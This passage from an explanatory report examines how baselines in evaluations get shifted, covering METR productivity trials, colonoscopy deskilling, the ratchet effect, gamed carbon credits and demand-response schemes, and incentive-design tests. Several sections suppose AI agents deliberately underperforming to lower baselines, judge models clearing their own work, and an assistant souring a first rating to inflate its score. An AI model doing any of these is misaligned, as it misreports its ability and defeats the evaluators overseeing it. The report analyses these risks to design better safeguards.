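where $s$ is the agent's result, $s_0$ is the result of a submission that does nothing useful, and $s_{\text{gold}}$ is the result that would have won a gold medal in the original competition. In one competition, on detecting insults in online comments, guessing scores 0.5 and a gold medal took 0.833. An agent that reaches 0.75 gets 75. The human competitors finished long ago, so the agent cannot tune them badly or leave the best ones out. New research questions rarely come with such a record, though, and that is where a research agent has the most freedom to choose its own comparison.

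### Models that help to build their own tests

Developers increasingly use AI to build and check tests. To set the preset baselines in *SOL-ExecBench*, for example, Lin and colleagues had several agents work on each task independently, shared the correct solutions among them between rounds, and kept the fastest valid kernel as the baseline for later agents to beat.

This gives a model a possible reason to underperform, as with the hidden abilities discussed in the previous section. Suppose the limit is 4 ms, and the first agents could write a kernel that takes 6 ms but submit one that takes 10 ms. A later agent that submits the 6 ms kernel will score 0.75. If the first agents had done their best, the same kernel would only have matched the baseline and scored 0.5. Nothing suggests that the agents did this, and all of them would have had to hold back, since the fastest kernel becomes the baseline.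 But the checks on new baselines would be unlikely to catch it, because people review each proposed baseline for cheating that makes it look too fast, and one that is too slow contains nothing suspicious.

Models also judge each other's work, and sometimes perhaps their own. Zhang and colleagues asked two of the seven models in their study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to inspect 453 kernels that had passed every test and still beat the baseline. The two judges agreed in flagging six kernels, and a manual review found that four were real cheats. If a kernel is flagged only when both judges vote to flag it, a model could clear its own kernels by never flagging them. There is no sign that either did this, but a judge from outside the competition would remove the possibility.

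Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to label the working records of five agents, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself. The labels did not affect any scores, and the researchers didn't rely on them alone. One label recorded whether the effect of an agent's change had depended on the program's settings or on which parts of the code ran. A reviewer checked 40 records where the model had reported such a dependency and 40 where it had not. The reviewer confirmed 34 of the first 40 but also found a dependency in 15 of the others, which a check of only the flagged records would have missed.

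## What if using AI changes the people or systems it is compared with?

Researchers measure how much an AI tool helps by comparing work done with it to work done without it. But the people working without AI have often used it before, and this can change what they are willing or able to do unaided. When it does, the baseline changes, although neither the tool nor its developer is trying to change it.

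### Programmers who don't want to work without AI

The best-known example comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks from those projects, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed, mostly using the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and 110 without it. The effect of AI is

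$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI forbidden}]} - 1,$$

so the average time without AI is the reference point.

After adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks, Becker and colleagues found that the programmers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

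Because the programmers listed their tasks before the coin flip, AI could not affect which tasks went into which group. It could still affect which tasks they listed and whether they took part.

Both problems appeared in a larger experiment that METR began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call its data an unreliable signal, mainly because more programmers declined to take part if they had to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

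Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI saves 1 hour on six of them and 8 hours on the other four, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the programmer submits only the first six tasks to the experiment, it compares 60 hours with 54 and finds a saving of 10%. That result is too low for the programmer's work as a whole, even if a fair coin flip decides which of the submitted tasks are done with AI.

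A few programmers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip assigned them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest of these tasks, the average time without AI will be too short, which again makes AI look less useful.

METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. AI's growing usefulness is probably the main reason people dropped out, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Programmers also often did other work while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

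A reanalysis supports METR's view that the missing tasks bias the estimated speedup downward. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks resemble the tasks with the 12% speedup, including them would raise the average. But nobody timed the missing tasks, so the size of the bias is unknown.

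Surveys are cheaper than trials. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Asked about the value of their work, respondents gave lower median answers, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR treats these figures cautiously because the programmers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR also warns that trials may become more expensive, because working without AI takes more and more extra effort.

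METR's most recent experiment, the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), has no group without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

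This design stops participants from choosing their tasks and doesn't require anyone to give up AI. But the reference point is now an earlier model, so the experiment can't show how fast people are compared with working unaided. If Opus 4.6 already doubled people's speed, Fable 5 makes them about 3.6 times as fast as they would be unaided, but if Opus 4.6 halved their speed, Fable 5 still leaves them slightly slower than they would be unaided.

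### Doctors who lose practice

Habit can also make AI look more useful than it is. One of METR's programmers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If people get slower at working without AI, its measured benefit will grow.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on.

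They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done in the three months after it. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk told *Fortune* (Rogelberg, 2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

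Patients in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the harm to patients is unclear.

Zhou (2025) says in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences between the patients probably remain. Zhou also notes that the study does not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find. This matters because the doctors may have been busier in the second period, for which the analysis covers 1,382 procedures, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. A heavier workload could have lowered detection without any loss of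 skill.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines. The data show a fall in detection, but its cause is uncertain, and the review also lists seasonal variation and general trends over time as possible explanations.

If skill does decline, a trial can overstate what a hospital gained by adopting the tool. Suppose doctors originally find adenomas in 30% of patients without AI and 35% with it. The table shows what could happen after a year of regular use.

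| Situation | Without AI | With AI | Measured benefit | Change from the original 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 35% | 5 points | +5 points |
| Only unaided skill falls | 24% | 35% | 11 points | +5 points |
| Both rates fall | 24% | 29% | 5 points | −1 point |

In the second row, the measured benefit has more than doubled, although patients examined with AI are no better off than at the start. In the third, the measured benefit is still 5 points, but patients examined with AI would have done slightly better if the hospital had never bought the tool. Even a trial that randomly assigns patients to be examined with or without AI over the same period can miss this, because the same doctors treat both groups.

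The measured benefit of 11 points is the correct estimate of how much detection would fall if the hospital switched the tool off tomorrow. A hospital that has never used the tool needs to know how much detection would improve over its doctors' present skill, which is 5 points. The first figure grows as people come to depend on the tool.

Budzyń and colleagues ask whether this has already inflated results in other trials. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it. If using AI had lowered all these doctors' unaided rates by 6 points, as in Poland, without changing their assisted rates, only 2 of the 8 points would be an improvement over their original unaided rates. Zhou considers the idea hard to support without checking whether the control-group doctors in each trial had used AI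 before.

### Starting from a low point

Before-and-after studies had trouble with their starting points long before AI. One old problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low or high result to be followed by one closer to the average. If results have an average of $\mu$ and a correlation of $\rho$ from one period to the next, the expected next result after a result of $x$ is, in the simplest case,

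$$\mu + \rho\,(x - \mu).$$

Suppose customer-service teams resolve 100 cases a month on average, and the correlation between a team's results in one month and the next is 0.5. A company gives an AI assistant to the teams that resolved only 80 cases in a month. Even without the assistant, those teams would resolve about $100 + 0.5 \times (80 - 100) = 90$ cases the following month, because part of their low result was bad luck. In a before-and-after comparison, the extra 10 cases would be wrongly attributed to the assistant.

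Ashenfelter's dip looks similar but has a different cause. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter found that the earnings of people who entered American job-training programmes had fallen in the year before. Such a fall may be temporary, and it may be why someone enrols. For example, a worker who normally earns $20,000 loses a job, earns $14,000 that year, takes a course and then earns $20,000 again. The course appears to have raised the worker's earnings by $6,000, even if it taught nothing.

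People may likewise first open a mood chatbot on an unusually bad day. If so, they would probably have felt somewhat better later without it.

Anyone who can choose when measurement starts can exploit both effects. Suppose monthly results vary independently around 100, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The worst of twelve months will be about 84 on average. A vendor who uses that month as the "before" figure can expect a gain of about 16 points, or 19%, the next month, even if the product has no effect.

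An AI system could produce the same gain without trying to mislead anyone. Suppose an assistant offers help only when it detects that someone is struggling. This is a sensible time to help, but it is also a low starting point, so users will tend to improve afterward whether or not the assistant did them any good.

Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation of the colonoscopy result. Detection would tend to fall if the centres had introduced AI after an unusually good period, but they introduced it as part of a trial, and nothing suggests that the start date depended on earlier results.

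### Predictions that change their own test

A predictive model can change the data that people use to judge it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which leads to public health measures that slow the spread. The forecast may then look wrong because people acted on it.

Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let $\theta$ be a model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that people would observe after deploying it. Let $\ell(z; \theta)$ be the model's loss on a data point $z$, which is a measure of its error. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

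$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z; \theta)].$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model brought about:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}[\ell(z; \theta)].$$

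Testing a model for optimality means evaluating each alternative on the data that alternative would produce, whereas testing for stability means evaluating every alternative on the data the current model produces.

Suppose a model forecasts the probability $p$ that a bank will fail, and a high forecast makes customers withdraw their money. A fairly strong bank fails with probability $0.2 + 0.5p$ and a weaker one with probability $0.3 + 0.5p$. The outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

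| Bank | Model | Forecast | Actual chance of failure | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Stable | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Stronger | Optimal | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Weaker | Stable | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Weaker | Optimal | 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The stable forecasts are accurate, but the optimal ones have a lower average loss despite being inaccurate, because they push the banks towards outcomes that are easier to predict. The stronger bank benefits, because a reassuring forecast halves its chance of failure. For the weaker bank, the model gets its lowest loss by forecasting certain failure, which raises the chance of failure from 60% to 80%. "Optimal" here means only that the loss is lowest, not that the outcome is good for anyone. Krueger and colleagues' news recommender had the same incentive to make its audience easier to predict.

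Developers often retrain a model on the data that followed its last release. Suppose they first forecast a 0% failure rate for banks like the stronger one, and 20% of them fail. They raise the forecast to 20%, and 30% fail. The next forecasts are 30% and 35%, and they keep rising toward 40%, where retraining no longer changes the forecast. The developers would then see a model that fits its data well, and they could not learn from those data that a different forecast would have led to fewer failures.

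*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that this kind of outcome is common. Any learning algorithm whose ordinary regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds will approach stability, no matter how its predictions affect the data. Both ordinary regret and stability compare the learner with the alternatives on a history that the learner produced, as in the workshop example.

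### Risk compared with what is already available

Some safety rules are based on an AI model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A new model that only matches one already on the market does not fit that description, so each release can raise the baseline for judging the next.

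Suppose novices have a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task with existing tools, and a rule allows any model that adds no more than 3 percentage points. Ten developers each release a model that adds 2 points to what was available before. Every model passes, but novices now have a 25% chance of success. If the rule had kept the original 5% as its baseline, the second model would have failed, because together with the first it adds 4 points.

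The case for marginal comparisons is that developers should judge a restriction by what it prevents. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one prevents little misuse and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. A rule based on total risk could also count harm against a model that people could cause with a search engine. The marginal comparison is appropriate for a single release, but it goes wrong when many developers use it in turn and nobody is responsible for the total risk.

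Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful help compared with a "baseline of tools available in 2021". Because the date is fixed, later releases cannot raise the baseline. But the framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

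For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run studies of how much AI improves people's performance. They warn that comparisons with an outdated baseline no longer match realistic conditions. But updating the baseline creates what one expert called a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the baseline hide a large change in what people can do.

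A fixed date is also hard to enforce in an experiment. To measure help relative to the tools of 2021, researchers need a control group that works without newer AI. One of the experts expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Even honest participants may struggle to avoid AI. In METR's first trial, programmers could use search engines on the tasks where AI was forbidden, although some search engines already used AI.

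## What do people do when they are paid for beating a baseline they can influence?

People also deliberately shift baselines when they are paid to beat them. Economists have studied this since the days of Soviet planning, and regulators have documented cases and the sums of money involved.

### The ratchet effect

A factory that does well this year may get a harder target next year. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes this practice as nearly universal in economic planning. Managers must weigh a higher bonus now against a lower one later, so they may produce less than they could, which economists call the ratchet effect.

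Suppose a factory earns a bonus of 1 rouble for every unit of output above its target, loses 1 for every unit below, and gets this year's output as next year's target. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be its output in the two years, $T_1$ the first target and $\delta$ the discount factor. The two bonuses are together worth

$$(y_1 - T_1) + \delta\,(y_2 - y_1) = (1-\delta)\,y_1 + \delta\,y_2 - T_1.$$

An extra unit in the first year earns the manager 1 rouble but costs $\delta$ roubles by raising the second year's target, for a net gain of $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.9$, that is 0.10 roubles. If the extra unit takes effort worth 0.30 roubles, the manager will produce it only in the second year, when no later target depends on it.

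Planners can soften the effect by moving the target only part of the way. Suppose they raise it by a fraction $\lambda$ of the amount by which output exceeded it. An extra unit then raises the next target by $\lambda$, the one after by $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and so on. Over a long series of years, the share of the reward that survives is

$$\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta(1-\lambda)}.$$

| Discount factor | Target moves all the way | Halfway | A tenth of the way |
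|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 9% |

Moving the target halfway helps less than one might expect, because part of the increase stays in every later target. Patience makes the problem worse. (Potential-based shaping relies on similar cancellation, but it adds progress rewards to a separate task reward, whereas here the difference is the whole reward.)

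A planner could avoid the problem by credibly promising never to raise the target. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) study a planner who cannot do this, for example because a successor might ignore the promise. In their model, a factory is either able or ordinary, and only the factory knows which.

Suppose making $y$ units costs an able factory $y^2/4$ and an ordinary one $y^2/2$. The planner pays 1 per unit, which is what a unit is worth, and charges a fee that leaves an ordinary factory with no profit. An able factory earns the most by making 2 units and an ordinary one by making 1. If the able factory makes only 1 unit, it gives up 0.25 in profit this year. But if this convinces the planner that the factory is ordinary, next year's fee will be 0.5 instead of 1. That saving is worth 0.45 today, so the factory gains by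 hiding its ability. To make hiding unprofitable, the planner would have to pay about 1.34 per unit in the first year, a third more than a unit is worth.

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects in the laboratory, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. The evidence from real firms is less clear. In annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, targets rose after good results, but managers tended to find the next target easier.

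One possible explanation follows from the two-year formula. A lasting improvement raises both $y_1$ and $y_2$, so it adds 1 rouble in the first year and nothing in the second. If the manager delays it until the second year, it is worth only $\delta$. The ratchet effect therefore discourages effort that a manager has to repeat every year, but not improvements that last.

### Waste gas that earned credits

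Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that traps 11,700 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, companies in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying it. Credits were calculated against a baseline in which the plant released the gas, so a plant could raise this baseline by producing more of it, up to a limit on how much production could earn credits.

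River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce* puts the payment at about $140,000 per tonne of HFC-23 destroyed, 70 times the cost of burning it. At those prices, a plant that makes and burns 100 tonnes earns $14 million and spends $200,000 on the burning. Making and burning another 20 tonnes earns it $2.8 million more, although it need not have made that gas. According to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), profits from the credits were up to five times those from selling the refrigerant.

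The manipulation showed up in the plants' own monitoring data. The campaign group EIA (2010) reports that several plants made exactly as much HCFC-22 each year as could earn credits, and that they had made less, or more variable amounts, before credits were available. Growing demand for refrigerant is unlikely to explain why output matched the credit limit year after year, though it could explain why output rose.

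The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the method. But campaigners analysed data from all the registered projects and asked for a revision, and a United Nations panel then confirmed that the method had major loopholes. The mechanism's board suspended the method in 2010 (Carbon Market Watch, 2011).

Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, evaluated the projects and proposed an ambitious benchmark for baseline emissions. Calel (2011), in a comment on the paper, found its evidence compelling and agreed that the safeguards had failed. A benchmark would remove part of the incentive to generate more waste. If it allowed credits for only 1 tonne of waste per 100 tonnes of refrigerant, a plant would earn nothing extra by letting its waste rise from 2 tonnes to 3. It could still earn more by making more refrigerant, unless production was also limited.

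The net damage to the climate is disputed. The rules also gave plants too little credit for some of the gas they destroyed, and by one estimate this nearly balanced the excess credits. The projects would then have been roughly neutral for the climate overall, but the under-crediting does not explain the pattern in the production data.

### Electricity that nobody saved

Grid operators pay large customers to use less electricity when supply is short. The operators calculate the reduction by subtracting a customer's actual use from its normal use, so a customer can earn more by making its normal use look higher.

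The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale electricity markets, investigated a paper mill in Maine that was paid for beating a baseline it could influence. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) sets out the facts that the owner, Rumford Paper, admitted. The mill used about 95 megawatts and usually generated nearly all of it on site. New England's grid operator set a new customer's baseline by averaging what the customer bought from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. over five working days.

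On a consultant's advice, Rumford turned its generator down during those hours in July 2007 and bought the missing power, which cost it an extra $120,000. Its purchases jumped to between 30 and 45 MW just before 7 a.m. and dropped to between 5 and 10 MW just after 6 p.m. Rumford then went back to running the generator normally. If it bought 10 MW against a baseline of 35 MW, the operator would count a reduction of 25 MW, although the mill was running as usual.

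The baseline was supposed to follow the customer's later use, but the operator left out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut consumption. Such a rule makes sense because without it, a customer who really cut its use would get a lower baseline and earn less for the next cut, as in the ratchet effect. Rumford exploited the rule by offering a reduction every working day at the lowest permitted price. The operator almost always accepted, so the inflated baseline hardly moved for six months. New England's electricity customers paid $3.34 million for these reductions, of which Rumford received $2.84 million.

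The grid operator's market monitor referred the case to FERC, which opened an investigation in March 2008. Rumford neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return its gains, but because it was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million in total, only $200,000 more than the company had received. Taking into account the $120,000 cost, the full settlement would have made the scheme unprofitable on average if the chance of getting caught was above 21%. With the reduced amount, that chance would have had to be above 89%.

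Another company, Lincoln Paper, was involved as well as Rumford. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) lists penalties of $5 million for Lincoln Paper, $7.5 million for the consulting firm and $1.25 million for the firm's managing member.

The second case concerns Camden Yards, Baltimore's baseball stadium. Another FERC *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how Enerwise, a company that enrolled customers in such programmes, chose to measure reductions against usage in the hours around each event. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them to turn on everything they could beforehand. For a test in August 2009, they switched on the stadium lights and air handlers, then powered them down 15 minutes before the test began.

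They did the same before three emergencies in 2010. On one of those days, witnesses told the grid operator that the lights were on when there was no game. The operator refused to use the hours before the event as a baseline, and the stadium still met its commitment under another method, so the extra consumption earned no money. Enerwise's improper profit of $20,726 came from a second generator that the stadium could not run reliably alongside the first. Enerwise agreed to repay the profit, pay a penalty of $780,000 and invest $500,000 in equipment, without admitting or denying a violation.

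The meter readings were accurate in both cases. Rumford did buy more power from the grid, and the stadium did use more, so more secure meters would not have helped.

### Paying for an honest target

If an agent knows more about its abilities than the designer does, the designer might let it choose its own target but pay it more for choosing a high one. Soviet planners introduced a bonus of this kind in 1971, and Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed it in 1976. The planners first propose a target $T_0$ with a bonus $P_0$. The factory then reports its own target $\hat y$ and later produces $y$. Its total bonus is

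$$P = P_0 + \beta(\hat y - T_0) + \begin{cases} \alpha(y - \hat y) & \text{if } y \geq \hat y,\\ -\gamma(\hat y - y) & \text{if } y < \hat y,\end{cases}$$

with $0 < \alpha < \beta < \gamma$. A unit that the factory promises and delivers earns $\beta$. A unit above the promise earns only $\alpha$, and each missing unit costs $\gamma$. The Soviet rules required $\alpha$ to be at least 30% below $\beta$, and $\gamma$ at least 30% above it.

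Suppose the planners propose a target of 100 units with a bonus of 1,000 roubles, and the three rates are 6, 10 and 14. The factory knows it can make 120 units.

| Reported target | Bonus for the target | Adjustment for actual output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +120 | 1,120 |
| 120 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 140 | 1,400 | −280 | 1,120 |

The factory does best by reporting 120. It still influences its own target, but lowering the target would cut its bonus by more than beating the lower target would add.

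If the factory is unsure of its output, it should choose a target that it will meet with probability

$$\Pr(y \geq \hat y) = \frac{\gamma - \beta}{\gamma - \alpha}.$$

With rates of 6, 10 and 14, this is 50%, so the factory reports its median forecast. Planners who need a more reliable target could raise $\gamma$ to 22, and the factory would then choose a target it expects to meet 75% of the time.

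Honest reporting is no longer the factory's most profitable choice if the planners use the report to set the next proposed target. Suppose this year's report becomes next year's $T_0$, while $P_0$ stays at 1,000. If the factory reports 100 instead of 120, it loses 80 roubles this year, but its proposed target next year will be 20 units lower. The lower target is worth $10 \times 20 = 200$ roubles next year, or 180 today with a discount factor of 0.9. The factory therefore gains 100 roubles overall by understating its ability.

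Weitzman acknowledged that the scheme does not eliminate this problem, but thought it much less serious because the planners meant to fix their figures for five years at a time. A five-year delay may not be enough. If the report affected only the proposed target five years later, the lower target would still be worth 118 roubles today, more than the 80 the factory gives up. Freixas and colleagues also found a ratchet effect under the new scheme.

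### Golf's limit on how far a reference score can rise

In golf, a player's Handicap Index determines how many strokes they may subtract from their score, so that players of different ability can compete. A golfer who plays badly on purpose before a competition can raise their index and gain extra strokes.

The R&A's *Handicap Index Calculation*, part of the World Handicap System, averages the best 8 of a player's last 20 scores, after adjusting them for the difficulty of the course. A golfer who deliberately plays badly in 12 of the 20 rounds therefore still has eight honest scores to fill the average. The rules also compare each new index with the player's lowest index over the previous 365 days. They halve any increase beyond 3 strokes (the soft cap), and then limit the total increase to 5 (the hard cap). For a calculated increase of $x > 3$ strokes, the permitted increase is

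$$\min\left(5,\; 3 + \frac{x-3}{2}\right).$$

In an example from the USGA, a golf association, a player with a low index of 10.0 and a new calculation of 13.4 receives an index of 13.2. A calculation of 17.0 or more would give an index of 15.0. The index can fall without limit, and an exceptionally good score brings an extra reduction. The USGA says its system had no built-in cap before 2020, and club committees had to watch for extreme increases.

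The caps on handicap increases limit what a golfer can gain by playing badly, even if nobody can prove intent. But they apply only once a player has 20 scores, so someone who plays badly on purpose from the first round faces no cap until then. Because the 365-day window moves, a patient golfer could still add about 5 strokes a year to their handicap. The caps can also be unfair to a player whose game has really declined, and a committee may override them for illness or injury.

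### What carries over to AI agents

The arithmetic of the ratchet effect applies to any agent, human or not, that maximizes its total score over several rounds when its result in one round sets the baseline for the next. A developer can remove the incentive to hold back by training the agent to maximize only the current round's score, which a planner cannot do with a factory manager. But Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that some training methods can bring longer-term incentives back.

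An agent that speeds up code is in a better position than the factory, because a faster program usually stays fast. If the agent's score is the size of each gain, it has no reason to delay improvements. If it instead earns a fixed reward for every round with an improvement of at least 5%, it can earn two rewards by splitting an 11% improvement across two rounds.

Weitzman's scheme requires more, because the bonus has to matter more to the agent than anything else that depends on its report. If a developer asks a model to predict its own test score and then uses the answer to choose safeguards, the model's future conditions depend on its prediction, and the scheme fails for the same reason as in the factory. Golf's caps need only a record of past scores. For an AI model, the equivalent would be to limit how far a new result can fall below the best earlier one. This gives no protection on a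 new model's first test, and athletes can exploit the same gap by deliberately doing badly on a preseason concussion test.

The lessons about detection and fines are harder to transfer to AI agents. Investigators could reconstruct the electricity cases partly because the schemes needed several people, who exchanged emails and later testified. Rumford's managers had repeatedly asked the consultant whether the plan was legitimate. An AI agent working alone has no colleagues to question it, although its developer can keep complete logs. A fine has no direct effect on an agent that owns nothing. A developer can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward during training, but only when somebody detects the manipulation. If detection is rare, the penalty must be large to compensate, as in the Rumford calculation. Training on such penalties could also teach the agent to avoid detection instead of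 leaving the baseline alone.

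## Which designs stop an agent from moving the reference point?

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to answer customers in online chat. Customers rate their satisfaction from 0 to 100 after the assistant's first reply and again at the end, and the assistant's score is the last rating minus the first. If the assistant helps from the start, the ratings are 60 and 80, for a score of 20. If it opens with a slow and discouraging reply, the ratings are 40 and 76, so it gets a higher score of 36 even though the customer leaves less satisfied.

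A designer could have found this problem before collecting any ratings by drawing a causal influence diagram. Such a diagram contains the agent's decision, its score and the variables that connect them, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. Here two paths lead from the assistant's conduct to its score:

$$\text{conduct} \to \text{first rating} \to \text{score}, \qquad \text{conduct} \to \text{last rating} \to \text{score}.$$

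The designer wanted the path through the last rating. The one through the first rating is the problem.

### The path test

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this into a formal test. Let $U$ be the score and $X$ some other variable. Take an agent that already follows its best policy $\pi^*$, and change only $X$, giving it the value it would have had if the agent had chosen $d$ instead. The agent has a control incentive over $X$ if this can change its expected score, whichever best policy it follows:

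$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

The assistant's best policy is the slow start, which scores 36. If the first rating had been 60, as it is after a helpful reply, the same chat would have scored $76 - 60 = 16$. The assistant therefore has a control incentive over the first rating.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with one decision, some choice of numbers creates a control incentive over $X$ if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the score. Even with such a path, the numbers in a particular case may not create the incentive. Looking for a path is a way to check the independence condition for a reference point without measuring anything.

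An agent has a control incentive over something only if its conduct can affect that thing and that thing affects its score. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation but may have no way to bring it about. An earlier definition counted this as an incentive, but the paper's definition does not. Likewise, the assistant would score higher if customers arrived with easier problems, but it has no control incentive over the difficulty of those problems because its conduct doesn't affect it.

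The test relies on an accurate diagram, so a designer who leaves out an arrow will miss the incentive that runs along it. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it doesn't cover side effects. An agent with no incentive to influence a variable may still change it while pursuing something else.

### Six ways to protect a comparison

Most of the available designs remove an arrow into the reference point, or stop training from rewarding the agent for using it.

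| Design | What it assumes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference recorded and sealed before the agent can act | The agent had no earlier influence, and conditions stay similar | Accuracy, as the record ages | Anything the agent or an earlier version did before the recording |
| A calculated counterfactual | A good model of what would have happened otherwise | Building and checking the model | Errors in the model, including ones the agent caused |
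| A randomised control group at the same time | The agent can't identify or affect the group | Some people go without the agent, and results are noisy | Leaks through shared data, staff or markets |
| A limit from physics or outside data | The limit is correct and fits the task | Few tasks have one | Tampering with the agent's own result |
| Training that ignores the path | The designer knows the causal links and which ones to ignore | Lower scores, and some good plans that the agent never learns | Harm that the agent does without any incentive |
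| Truthful reporting by the agent | Honest reports pay best, and nothing else depends on them | Checking some reports against outcomes | Repeated attempts, and agents with something else to gain |

Sealing takes the least effort of these designs, but the record goes out of date, like the frozen running times and the mood chatbot's fixed reading. Suppose the company records an average satisfaction of 70 before it installs the assistant, then fixes a product fault, and that fix alone would have raised satisfaction to 78. If satisfaction reaches 80 with the assistant, the assistant will get credit for all 10 points even though it added only 2.

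External limits don't go out of date in the same way, but they are rare. A chip's maximum speed is one such limit, whereas nobody can calculate how satisfied a customer with a broken washing machine could possibly be.

### Calculating what would have happened

Everitt and colleagues apply their test to a recommender that can earn more clicks by changing its users' opinions. Their redesign rewards it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, so the users' actual opinions no longer affect the score.

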